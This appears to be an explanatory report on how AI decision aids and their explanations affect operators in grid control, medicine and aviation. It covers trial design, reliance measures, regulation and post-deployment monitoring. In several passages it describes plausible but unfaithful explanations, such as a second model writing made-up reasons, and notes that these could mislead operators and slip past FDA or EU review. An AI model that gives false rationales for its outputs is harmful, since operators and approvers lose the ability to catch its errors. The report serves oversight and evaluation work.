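Suppose a grid company wants to know whether to add a text rationale to an AI that recommends switching actions. It could run the trial like this:

1. Recruit operators who would use the tool at work, including some who are still in training.
2. Take cases from past shifts and have experts agree in advance which actions are acceptable. If a case has no single right answer, as with most diversions of aircraft, they can list the clearly unsafe ones instead.
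3. Choose the wrong recommendations from mistakes the AI made in testing. Invented errors are often too obvious, like the extreme drug doses in the intensive-care simulation.
4. Randomly assign operators to three groups: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the same recommendation with the rationale.
5. Give every group the tools, interruptions and deadline of a real shift. If an overload allows 15 minutes, the trial should too, and the phone should keep ringing.
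6. Mix right and wrong recommendations in random order, and don't reveal which were wrong until the end.
7. Record each decision, how long it took, and whether the operator opened the rationale or ran a simulation.
8. Publish the plan, including the main measure, before collecting any data.

Comparing the two AI groups isolates the effect of the rationale, as long as both groups see identical recommendations. The group without AI shows how often operators would make the same mistake unaided. Suppose 10% of operators open the wrong line without AI, 35% do so when the AI recommends it, and 50% do so when the AI also gives a rationale. The recommendation then adds 25 percentage points to the error rate, and the rationale adds another 15.

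Nothing else on the screen should reveal which recommendations are wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed this way, in which 240 people judged used-car prices. The AI assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications, then combined the two assessments. It was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, while seeing a disagreement made no difference. Explanations also made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

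In a hospital, agreement between an X-ray and a blood test may be real evidence. Before displaying this agreement, a designer should find out how much more often the AI is right when its sources agree.

The company could also add a fourth group that sees an empty rationale, such as "recommended because of current grid conditions". If operators find it as persuasive as the real one, they are responding to the presence of a reason, not its content. This is worth testing because Zewe reports that lay people in Xu and colleagues' study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

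### How many mistakes the trial needs

Suppose operators catch 60% of wrong recommendations without a rationale, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 45%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge is roughly

*n* = 16 × *m*(1 − *m*)/*d*²

where *m* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Here *m* is 0.525 and *d* is 0.15, so *n* is about 177. If each operator judges six wrong recommendations, each group needs about 30 operators. The true number is higher because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the company must multiply by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, which brings the total to about 45 operators per group.

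Few control rooms have that many operators. Only eight senior operators use GridOptions, for instance. A small company could run a joint trial with others, or have each operator work both with and without the rationale. The second approach needs fewer people, but they may carry habits from one condition into the next. For this reason, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) left such experiments out of its meta-analysis. A trial with eight operators could still reveal a very large harm, but finding no significant difference would not be evidence of safety.

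The AI's error rate is another compromise. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator would have to work through about 600 cases to see six mistakes, so researchers make the AI err much more often in trials than it would at work. This probably makes overreliance look rarer than it is, because people who keep seeing bad advice have more reason to check. Starting with a long run of good advice would make the trial more realistic.

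### Why satisfaction, trust and agreement are poor measures

Questionnaires about satisfaction and trust measure how people feel about an AI. One of the melanoma studies found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, but this is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify them. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. People who reported more reliance also tended to use the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less. Higher trust could therefore mean that operators have stopped checking the AI's advice.

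Agreement with the AI rises just as much when people accept bad advice as when they accept good advice, even though it looks more objective because it measures behavior. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common versions. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

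### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate good advice from bad. The operator decides, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases that the operator gets right in the end, out of those in which the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right.
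- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases that the operator gets right in the end, out of those in which the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions:

| Operator's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
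| Total | | 100 | 77 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 3/12, or 25%. The operators' accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, and their final decisions agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. If a report gave only accuracy and agreement, the results would look excellent, although the operators gave up nine of the 12 correct judgments that the AI contradicted.

A trial needs to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no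 significant effect on relative self-reliance.

Neither measure counts the eight cases in which both the operator and the AI were wrong, so they would not show whether an explanation makes operators more certain of a shared mistake. Asking operators to decide before they see the AI's advice may itself make them think harder. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order. If the real tool will show its advice immediately, some operators in the trial should see it immediately too. Researchers can then compare these operators' mistakes with those of the group without AI.

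Fok and Weld's standard is to defer to whoever is more likely to be right. The operators in the example deferred too little by that standard, since accepting all the advice would have made them right in 80 cases instead of 77. But a company that cares most about a few dangerous mistakes should give more weight to the nine lost judgments.

### Asking questions about a drone alarm

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* to compare two ways of presenting the same kinds of explanation. In their experiment, 57 people reviewed alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The participants had experience with AI, but the paper does not describe them as working drone operators.

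Every participant saw the AI's verdict on each of 20 alerts. One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with feature attributions, charts of how each input affected the output, the changes that would have altered the verdict, and a tool for trying other values. The third group could ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model ran the same methods and summarized the results. The AI was wrong on six alerts. The researchers included some wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and some correct ones with low scores, so participants couldn't rely on the confidence score.

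| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, and both made people much more likely to abandon a correct judgment when the AI was wrong. The conversation raised agreement with the AI the most, but accuracy was slightly lower than with the dashboard. Accepting every AI verdict would have scored 70%, and people who used the conversation did hardly better.

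The questionnaires would have pointed to the opposite choice. Participants rated the conversation 4.10 and the dashboard 3.90 for usefulness and related qualities, and they trusted the two about equally. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer was easier to accept without inspecting the data.

The evidence that the conversation was worse than the dashboard is tentative. The paper tests for differences among all three groups but does not directly compare the conversation and dashboard groups, and each group had only about 19 people. The test results for reliance also look too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so much, perhaps because the analysis counted several results from each person as if they were independent. The participants were also reviewing past incidents, and someone handling a live attack would have less time to ask questions.

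### How a misleading explanation can win on average

Xu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public as well as physicians. The public participants had no medical background and were not operators, so their results can't be used to predict how a dermatologist or a grid operator would behave. But the study gives separate figures for right and wrong advice, so readers can calculate how an explanation's benefit depends on the AI's accuracy.

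Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two, an accuracy of 83.3%. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the net effect of its help is

*p* × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right, in points | Change when it was wrong | Net effect at 83.3% AI accuracy | AI accuracy needed to do better than no AI |
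|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Text rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The text rationale did the most harm when the AI was wrong, yet it had the best average. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the gain and loss cancel out when 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), which is at about 57.5%. Below that accuracy, the rationale does worse than the prediction alone.

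At 57.5% accuracy, though, each would leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than they were without AI. So if only average accuracy mattered, the rationale would be the better choice whenever the AI was accurate enough to be useful.

These break-even points are approximate because they assume that people would respond to each piece of advice in the same way if the AI were less accurate. They might instead learn to distrust it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays, but the extra loss with the rationale when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035).

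The physicians' accuracy, by contrast, barely changed when the AI was wrong, though it had little room to fall. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A newly trained operator, or a veteran facing an unfamiliar fault, might be somewhere in between. A trial should therefore report trainees' results separately.

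### Rare mistakes with severe consequences

The calculation so far treats every answer as equally important. At 83.3% accuracy, the AI is right five times for every time it is wrong. The rationale's gain over those five cases is 5 × 13.4 = 67 points, and its loss on the sixth is 21.1. If losing a correct answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as gaining one does good, people would be better off without the AI.

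With melanoma, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed cancer can be fatal. Across all four displays, AI help raised accuracy by 6.1 points overall and by 11.1 points on harmless moles. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the gain on those must have been only about one point.

The problem is worse when an AI is nearly always right. Suppose a grid tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are good. An explanation raises operators' accuracy by two points on the good ones and lowers it by 40 points on the bad ones. Operators then make about 20 more correct decisions on the good recommendations and four fewer on the bad ones, so their average accuracy rises by about 1.6 points. If the 20 decisions each save a little money and one of the four causes a blackout, the explanation has made the grid less safe.

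A trial should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and list each dangerous mistake. The company should also decide in advance how large a fall in the share of errors caught it would tolerate. A strict limit requires a large trial. If operators normally catch 60% of errors, ruling out a fall of more than five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 wrong recommendations per group, and more after accounting for the similarity between decisions by the same operator. Most companies will have to accept a wider margin and keep looking for mistakes after installing the tool.

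### What explanations do on average

Two meta-analyses from 2026 provide context for the individual experiments. Both report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses in that earlier work came in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI.

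In an exploratory analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). But the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways. The gain was also measured against people working without AI, so it can't show what the explanation added to the AI's answer.

Haag separated those effects in 27 papers on classification tasks:

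| Comparison | Average effect on accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI with explanation, compared with no AI | +0.52 |
| AI with explanation, compared with AI alone | +0.09 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | +0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | +0.28 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the AI's answer. In the drone study, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 12 points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would amount to about one point. The dashboard's gain over no explanation in that study was around ten times as large, which is a reason to wait for a larger trial before relying on it. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the output.

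An explanation that helps a lot when the AI is right and hurts a lot when it is wrong could have an average effect near zero, the same as an explanation that everybody ignores. Haag's analysis combined cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so its results can't show which of these happened.

### When explanations have reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in work that Raees and Papangelis summarize, treat checking an AI as a matter of costs and benefits. People make the effort when a right answer is worth a lot to them, as when a mistake would mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss. They are more likely to accept the AI's answer when little depends on it, such as judging the mood of a tweet. Checking is worthwhile, roughly speaking, if

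(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (cost of the mistake) > effort of checking

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check or by making a check more likely to reveal a mistake. An explanation that only makes the AI seem competent leads people to think a mistake is less likely, so they check less. People also check less when the AI is very accurate, which is another reason to expect more overreliance at work than in a trial where the AI is often wrong.

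Fok and Weld's argument about verification fits this account, but they also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. Switching actions are an exception because operators can simulate them. No text rationale can make a diagnosis easy to verify if the deciding test result won't arrive until tomorrow.

A trial could test this idea by showing one group of grid operators a text rationale and another group a predicted line loading with a button to simulate it. If Fok and Weld are right, the second group should catch more of the wrong recommendations, but only those whose faults the simulation can reveal. The trial should also include errors the simulation can't reveal, such as an outdated forecast, to find out whether a reassuring simulation makes operators less likely to notice them.

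Explanations may also help if they expose inconsistent reasoning by the AI. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. This safeguard could weaken as language models get better at writing consistent arguments for wrong conclusions.

Measures that don't depend on explanations have had some success too. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. Showing people similar cases, feature attributions or uncertainty generally made no difference. Most of that evidence comes from lay people, who had less knowledge of their own to fall back on.

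Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combining explanations with feedback on outcomes looked promising. This finding comes from comparing different studies, so an experiment needs to confirm it. People who learn which answers were wrong can work out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Instructors can easily give such feedback after each case in a simulator. On a ward, the right answer may emerge days later or never, so a trial of feedback should test operators again some weeks after the feedback stops.

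## Approving an explained system and watching it in use

The European and American rules on AI explanations do not clearly require a trial in which the tool gives wrong advice before it goes into service. They mostly call for explanations that people can understand, and give little guidance on how to check that an explanation accurately describes the model. Much of that work falls to whoever approves the system at a hospital, airline or grid company.

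### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main transparency duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital, not the doctor who reads its output.

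The provider must also supply correct instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 does not expressly require each explanation on the screen to be correct. A provider could truthfully write that the system "displays a short summary of reasons" even if a second model generates made-up reasons afterward.

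A regulator could reply that nobody can interpret an output properly from false reasons. That reading is sensible, but no regulator has had to enforce it on high-risk systems, because the duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for many high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives a date of August 2, 2028.

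Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to what operators need. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. But the article does not set a test for overreliance, and people who are aware of the tendency may still over-rely on the system.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, not to operators. The right excludes critical infrastructure, so residents who lose power after a bad switching action could not use it. It also covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which leaves out most AI in medical devices. Where the right applies, the deployer has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than a faithful account of the model.

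Providers of grid tools check their own compliance, whereas medical devices that carry more than minimal risk usually need approval from an outside organization called a notified body. A grid tool is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the provider of a planning aid like GridOptions might argue that its tool isn't one.

### The FDA's rule on independent review

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product at all. Software for clinicians is exempt from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

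1. It does not analyze medical images or signals.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results.
3. It supports the clinician's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

The latest interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29. Under it, most of the medical AI described so far would count as a device. A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, with or without a heat map. A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth, because the FDA considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. A small change in purpose can affect whether the FDA enforces the device rules. It does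 not intend to enforce them for one example of software that predicts future heart problems, but it would if the same software predicted problems within the next 24 hours.

For less urgent tools, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. This would help operators find out what information the tool lacked, which is one of the most useful questions they ask.

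One of the FDA's examples shows where a plausible explanation could pass review. A program reads a patient's record and mammogram report and suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision isn't urgent, but the program fails the fourth condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, give enough detail about its training and test data, or identify the key variables behind each recommendation.

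The supplier could fill the last gap with a list of variables. A language model that saw only the recommendation and the patient's record might write a list as convincing as one from the program itself. A false list should fail the condition because it does not give the real basis for the recommendation. But the guidance describes no test that would expose it, and the FDA expects developers to need usability testing only "in some cases".

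The supplier can also decide that its product is exempt, in which case the FDA does not review it before sale. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) reports that changes made in January allow more products to reach the market this way. A persuasive but false explanation could therefore help a product avoid the review that might have shown the explanation to be false.

The fourth condition also concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study could read GPT-4's reasons but do not seem to have weighed them carefully.

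### EASA's objectives for pilots and controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for faithfulness. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA distinguishes the explanations engineers need from "operational explainability", which is for people such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. Its examples of systems that need operational explainability include an assistant that recommends an airport for a diversion.

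EASA wants these explanations to be clear and to help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. Their detail and timing should suit the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation, and users should be able to ask for more. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. It expects users to draw on what they learned in training, and calls this "latent explainability". F-16 pilots already rely on it when their aircraft pulls up automatically.

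Another objective, EXP-17, is that the supplier should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests in detail how to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, level of detail and timing, but it gives no method for EXP-17, which is a single sentence. EASA's examples of techniques for engineers include saliency maps and local approximation, which is how LIME works, and suppliers may use the same techniques to meet objectives for operators. Both techniques can misdescribe a model. A supplier could therefore document in detail that pilots understand its saliency map, but offer little more than an assurance that the map is valid.

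EASA also suggests that users with little trust might want more detail to build their trust and accept the decision. An approver should be wary of acceptance as a goal, because someone who distrusts a bad recommendation needs an explanation that helps them reject it.

The rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper for comment, extending its coverage to systems that learn by trial and error and systems that may operate with no human present. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that the European aviation standards body EUROCAE was working on a dedicated AI standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

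These documents have to address a problem that ordinary aviation software doesn't pose. Certifiers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it. A neural network's behavior comes from its training data and learned weights, so there is no such code to inspect.

In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) offers aviation authorities a useful question: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" It also suggests that some tools that approved aviation organizations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies every output. This condition is stricter than the FDA's because someone must actually check the outputs, not just have the opportunity to.

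### Grid control rooms

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, according to the American Public Power Association. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, the white paper is not enforceable, so a North American company largely has to decide for itself whether an explanation is good enough. In Europe, the AI Act will apply to grid tools that qualify as high-risk.

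A grid company could use ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification that sets out what users, developers, auditors and regulators each need from explanations over an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Such specifications are voluntary, but a company can write their requirements into a contract.

| Rules | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must the supplier test it on users? | Who checks? | How a merely plausible explanation could pass |
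|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Not expressly | No specific test of the explanation | The provider for grid tools; usually a notified body for medical devices | The instructions accurately describe a feature that produces false reasons |
| FDA exemption | Implied, but with no test | Only "in some cases" | The developer | The screen lists sensible variables that did not drive the output |
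| EASA concept paper | Yes, as "validity", but with no method | Implied by the objectives on understanding | Aviation authorities | Detailed evidence of clarity hides weak evidence of validity |
| NERC | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | The grid company | The company doesn't ask |

### Evidence to demand before approval

An approver can ask for more than these rules require. Six items would cover the main risks:

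1. **A precise statement of what the explanation claims**, and which program produces it. The supplier should disclose whether a second model writes the text.
2. **Faithfulness tests suited to the form of explanation**, run on realistic cases, with the failures included. The approver should be able to run the model independently.
3. **A trial with the intended operators** in which some advice is wrong and one group does not see the explanation.
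4. **The time operators take to check the explanation**, compared with the time they will have at work.
5. **Accuracy on local data**, broken down by the kinds of patient, flight or grid condition the tool will meet, and compared with an interpretable model.
6. **A plan for monitoring and updates**, including who can switch the tool off and what would make them do it.

If a supplier can't provide the second item, the company could remove the reasons and show only the recommendation with facts that operators can check. If the third is missing, the company may still be able to introduce the system on a limited scale under close supervision, but it should not count the explanation as a safeguard.

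Small sessions with operators can reveal problems before a full trial. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud as they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its plan. The controllers noticed that Hawk, an agent that follows written rules, was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing".

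The highlighting showed the controllers what Hawk was reacting to, and they could tell from their own knowledge that it was being too cautious. The other agent, Falcon, displayed complete plans for all the aircraft involved, which the controllers appreciated but found harder to interpret. These preliminary sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the displays would improve live control. But the controllers did find a fault in Hawk that a questionnaire about clarity could easily have missed.

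### When a faithful explanation goes out of date

A system that passes every test can still become unsafe when conditions change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital turned off the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients. So many had a fever from the virus that fever was no longer as good a sign of bacterial sepsis.

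If the alarm had come with a feature attribution that correctly listed fever as a main reason for a high score, that explanation would have been just as faithful in April as in January. The model's reasoning had become much less reliable by then, but retesting the explanations would not have revealed this. Michigan needed people who noticed that the alarms were wrong and a committee with the authority to act.

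EASA's concept paper has a good specification for the records this kind of monitoring needs. The records should show when the system departed from its expected behavior and how badly, the sequence of inputs and outputs, and how the user and the system interacted. The paper calls for both the organization using the system and its supplier to monitor it, since the organization can see how people use it and the supplier may see problems that affect several customers. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires instructions on how to collect and interpret a system's logs, where relevant.

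### Override rates

An override is a decision to reject the AI's advice. The overall override rate is easy to calculate but can hide a serious decline, as in this invented example of a grid tool that makes 1,000 recommendations every three months:

| | First three months | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations overridden | 38 of 950 (4%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| Bad recommendations overridden | 30 of 50 (60%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
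| All overrides | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |

The total has not changed, but operators now accept 39 bad recommendations instead of 20. They are also rejecting more good ones.

To get these figures, the company has to find out which recommendations were good. Reviewers need a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides and accidents, because operators may accept bad advice without any harm resulting. A grid company can rerun the sampled recommendations in a simulator under the conditions that occurred. A hospital can ask specialists to judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice or the original doctor's decision.

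Small numbers are a problem here too. If there are 50 bad recommendations in each period, a fall in the override rate from 60% to 22% is very unlikely to be chance, but if there are only five, a fall from three overrides to one could easily be. Companies with few errors to study could pool their data or add wrong recommendations to regular simulator training.

Overrides can increase for reasons other than a failed explanation. Procter and colleagues found that controllers became more negative about an agent as they watched it repeat the same mistake. They could also distrust a safe and transparent agent if its decisions fell short of their professional standards. Asking operators for a brief reason when they override the AI would help separate bad advice from poor explanations, if answering takes only a few seconds.

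### Time spent and model updates

The system can record whether operators open an explanation and how long it stays on the screen. If the time falls from 40 seconds to five, operators may have learned to read it quickly, or they may have stopped reading it. The company can find out which by comparing the time with how often they catch errors. If they catch as many errors as before, there's little reason to worry.

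Every update calls for a new comparison, even if the supplier describes it as minor. The company should keep a fixed set of past cases and run them through the old and new versions. Two patterns deserve attention:

- **The advice stays the same but the reasons change.** The model may now rely on different inputs, or the supplier may have changed only the program that writes the explanation.
- **The advice changes but the reasons stay the same.** The explanation may be leaving out whatever caused the change.

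Either pattern can have a harmless cause, such as two meters that measure the same line. But the company should still repeat the faithfulness tests before operators see the new version, and tell them what has changed. Otherwise, an operator who spent a year learning when the old version was unreliable may apply those lessons to a model that fails in different situations.

### Loss of skill

Operators may also become worse at doing the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterward.

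The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The tool also pointed out possible growths without giving reasons for a diagnosis. Still, a fall of six percentage points is large enough that any hospital introducing a similar tool should check for a similar drop.

Explanations would also become less useful if staff lost their skills. A checkable explanation protects the patient only if the doctor can still tell whether the X-ray shows an enlarged heart. New staff may never learn to make that judgment without help.

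The most direct way to monitor skill is to have operators regularly handle some cases without the AI, preferably in a simulator or on past cases, and compare the results with their performance before they had it. If operators must enter their own decision before they see the AI's advice, the tool collects similar evidence every day. If unaided performance declines, the company can schedule more practice without the AI or limit the tool to cases where it helps most.

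### Who takes the blame

Some critics argue that human oversight of machines protects manufacturers more than users. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

Requiring explanations could make this worse. If a doctor follows bad advice, the supplier can point out that the reasons were on the screen and that the doctor was supposed to review them. The supplier could also cite the FDA's exemption, which assumes that clinicians will rely on their own judgment. But the doctor may have had 30 seconds to read the reasons and no way to tell that they were false.

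The usual reply is that operators are responsible anyway. A pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft whether or not an app explains its recommendation, so removing the explanation would only leave the pilot with less information. Records can also protect operators by showing that the screen displayed a false figure or hid a warning. EASA notes that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, although judicial investigations also take place.

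There is good reason to give operators accurate information, but seeing an explanation doesn't mean an operator could have caught the error. The trial results are much better evidence of whether the operator could have. If 80% of comparable operators missed the same kind of error under realistic conditions, most of the responsibility belongs with those who designed and approved the system. A hospital or grid company could make this explicit by agreeing with its supplier, before installation, that displaying an explanation does not transfer liability for errors that operators in the trial usually missed.
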